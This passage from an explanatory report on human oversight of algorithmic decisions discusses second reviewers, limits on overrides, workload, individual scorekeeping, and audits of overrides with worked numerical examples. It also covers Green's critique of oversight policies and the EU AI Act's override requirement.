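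How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose a system gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong. Each reviewer, working alone, would correct half of those errors and overturn 5 percent of the 920 correct results.

| Rule for overriding | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40 | 46 | 86 |
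| Two must agree, and their mistakes are unrelated | 20 | 2 | 62 |
| Two must agree, but they judge every case alike | 40 | 46 | 86 |
| As in the second row, but a third decides if they disagree | 40 | 7 | 47 |

A single reviewer makes the system's results worse. Requiring two reviewers to agree on each override stops nearly all the bad ones but also half the good ones, which a third reviewer can restore. If the reviewers share a stereotype or a rule of thumb, as the restaurant inspectors seem to have done, a second reviewer adds work without improving the results.

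These figures are invented, and the EDPS reports no trial that measured the effect on real overrides. Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces at a distance, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule guards against accepting a false match, so it doesn't restrict overrides.

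### Limits on the size of a change

A rule could let officers change someone's risk level by only one step. This would limit the damage from any distortion, including anger or favouritism, without anyone having to identify it.

The best support for limiting the size of overrides comes from federal probation, where officers were poor at judging who needed a large change rather than a small one. A one-level limit would have kept the ranking closer to the original, which was more accurate. That estimate is based on past decisions, though, and officers who could make only small changes might make more of them. Allowing small changes might also reduce algorithm aversion, because even slight control over a result makes people more willing to use an algorithm.

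The limit would be harmful in a broken-leg case. If a violent man has just moved in with a family, raising their risk score by one point is useless. Some of Zalando's profitable price cuts may also have worked because managers could exceed the algorithm's limits. A sensible rule would therefore allow a larger change once a second person has verified a specific new fact.

### Workload limits

Workload limits are meant to prevent fatigue and careless shortcuts. The evidence that ordinary tiredness distorts decisions is weak, and none of it shows that tired people override more. In the joke-recommendation experiment, people under time pressure accepted more of the algorithm's advice. Giving people more time is therefore more likely to preserve good overrides than to prevent bad ones.

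People given too much to check may also find the work pointless. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI graded poorly. The researchers used these small workshops to explore how people experience the task, so the results don't show which approach catches more errors. They suggest that an institution should decide which cases deserve attention instead of leaving each reviewer to choose in a hurry.

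### Individual scorekeeping

A record of each person's overrides and how they turned out could reveal overconfidence, a hidden preference or a habit of distrusting the system. Such a record can be informative, since among the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second half.

Showing people their results may not help them improve. In Green and Chen's experiment, people's predictions got worse when they learned the outcome of each case. A summary of 100 cases might work better, but Green and Chen didn't test that.

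A badly chosen score can also distort decisions in a new way. If a court scores judges only on crimes committed by people they released, a judge can get a perfect score by jailing everyone. The score also has to count needless detentions, which nobody can observe directly. An institution that can't estimate them would do better to review a sample of decisions than to publish a ranking of its decision-makers.

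### How to audit overrides

Override rates are easy to record but hard to interpret. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed it in 95 percent of cases. That could mean officers trusted it blindly or that it was nearly always right.

A better audit examines both overrides and acceptances. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions in a year, and staff override 100 and accept 900. The institution picks 50 of each at random. Experienced reviewers decide these cases afresh, without seeing the system's result or the final decision. They conclude that 20 of the 50 overrides were right and 2 of the 50 accepted results were wrong.

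| Type of decision | Found in the sample | Scaled up to the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| Right override | 20 of 50 | 40 of 100 |
| Wrong override | 30 of 50 | 60 of 100 |
| Wrong acceptance | 2 of 50 | 36 of 900 |

The system alone made about 40 + 36 = 76 errors. Staff corrected 40 of these, more than half, but introduced 60 new ones. The final decisions therefore contain about 60 + 36 = 96 errors, 20 more than the system made alone.

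The 36 wrong acceptances are in both totals, so they don't affect the comparison. If all errors are equally serious, overrides help when more than half are right. If correcting an error does twice as much good as a wrong override does harm, the 40 right overrides outweigh the 60 wrong ones. The institution should decide how to weigh the two before it sees the results.

The sample of 50 accepted cases is too small to give a good estimate of how many errors staff are missing. With 2 errors in 50, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1 and 14 percent, or roughly 10 to 120 of the 900 cases. Checking 400 accepted cases and finding the same rate would narrow the range to roughly 3 to 6 percent.

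The estimate for overrides is more precise because the reviewers examined half of them. Probably between 30 and 50 of that year's overrides were right. The overrides therefore added between zero and 40 errors, and the audit is fairly good evidence that they didn't help. It is a weaker guide to next year's overrides, of which about 28 to 54 percent could plausibly be right.

All of this depends on the reviewers having a reliable reference answer. If they misjudge one case in 25, they will report about 2 errors in 50 accepted cases even if all 50 decisions were correct. Their mistakes matter much less in the sample of overrides, where right and wrong decisions are more evenly balanced.

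Sometimes there is no agreed standard of fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose supplier counts a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of another's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. An employer may still consider that fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't simply adopt the supplier's threshold. Anyone auditing overrides made for fairness would first have to settle which standard applies.

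Reviewers can also be wrong because the file is incomplete. If a man told his officer about a planned attack and the officer didn't write it down, a reviewer will count a good override as a mistake. Staff should record new facts when they learn them, separately from their conclusion, so the reviewer can see the facts without learning the decision.

Test cases with known answers avoid some of these problems. Software sometimes adds a fake weapon to the X-ray images that luggage screeners check, and the screeners learn at once whether they spotted it. An institution could similarly give its staff invented cases in which the automated decision is wrong. It would also need to include some in which the decision is correct, or staff would learn that overriding is always the right answer.

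Audits can also show where the system needs to change. If people keep overriding it for the same good reason, it should be corrected so that they no longer need to. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the person who checks single outputs from people who look for patterns over days or weeks and can redesign the system. At Alibaba, researchers identified the orders for which packers would probably reject the recommended box and changed those recommendations. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that overrides then fell by 19.3 percent and packing time by 4.5 percent.

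### Should institutions have to prove that oversight works?

Most institutions adopt human oversight without any such audit. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills and official guidance documents from around the world. He argues that these policies rely on people to do things that most research suggests people can't do reliably. He thinks the policies also make matters worse, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

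Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it should have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would then publish this explanation, and could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. Adding a human reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or can't be trusted.

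This would force agencies to test the controls described above. But an agency without enough evidence might go back to unaided human judgement, which often predicts less well and has never had to pass such a test. A small randomised trial could provide the missing evidence. The child-protection trial by Grimon and Mills produced the kind of evidence Green wants.

Another objection doesn't depend on accuracy. Green cites Binns (2020), who argues that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical questions or a person's particular circumstances. Someone facing prison or the loss of a child may be owed a decision by a person who can listen and respond, even if a formula would make fewer mistakes on average. An audit that found 96 errors with human decisions and 76 without them wouldn't refute this argument. But Green also cites Huq (2020), who questions a general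 right to a human decision.

The argument is strongest for questions of blame, mercy or fairness, which risk scores aren't designed to answer. It is much weaker for pure forecasts, and it doesn't justify overrides made out of spite or for money, because someone detained over an official's bad temper hasn't received individual justice either. Institutions can respect the argument by guaranteeing a hearing with someone who can change the result and must give reasons that others can check.

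### Discretion for people who use it well

If some people override well and others badly, an institution could let only the good ones do it, but they are hard to identify. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had heard an average of about 600 cases each, and the researchers still needed random assignment to measure their performance.

Most employers have far less evidence. Suppose 20 officers choose when to override no better than a coin toss would, and auditors check 20 overrides by each. About one of the officers will be right at least 14 times by luck alone and will look talented. If an officer is right in 60 percent of overrides, auditors would need to check about 100 of them to see clearly that the officer does better than chance, which would take a decade at ten overrides a year.

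Granting discretion by type of case is often more practical, because an institution can combine the records of many people. The car-parts retailer could let its merchants override the tool for growing products, where their overrides improved profits, and restrict overrides for other products. Zalando's experiments came closest to testing this idea directly, because they measured the effect of blocking only the overrides that looked most harmful. Blocking them raised profit in the first experiment, but the second was less conclusive.

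The AI Act will limit how far European institutions can restrict overrides of high-risk systems, because whoever oversees such a system must be able to override it. An institution could still choose its overseers by their record. Everyone else who works with the system would need a quick way to refer doubtful cases to an overseer, since the person who notices a wrong input or hears about a new danger may not be one.
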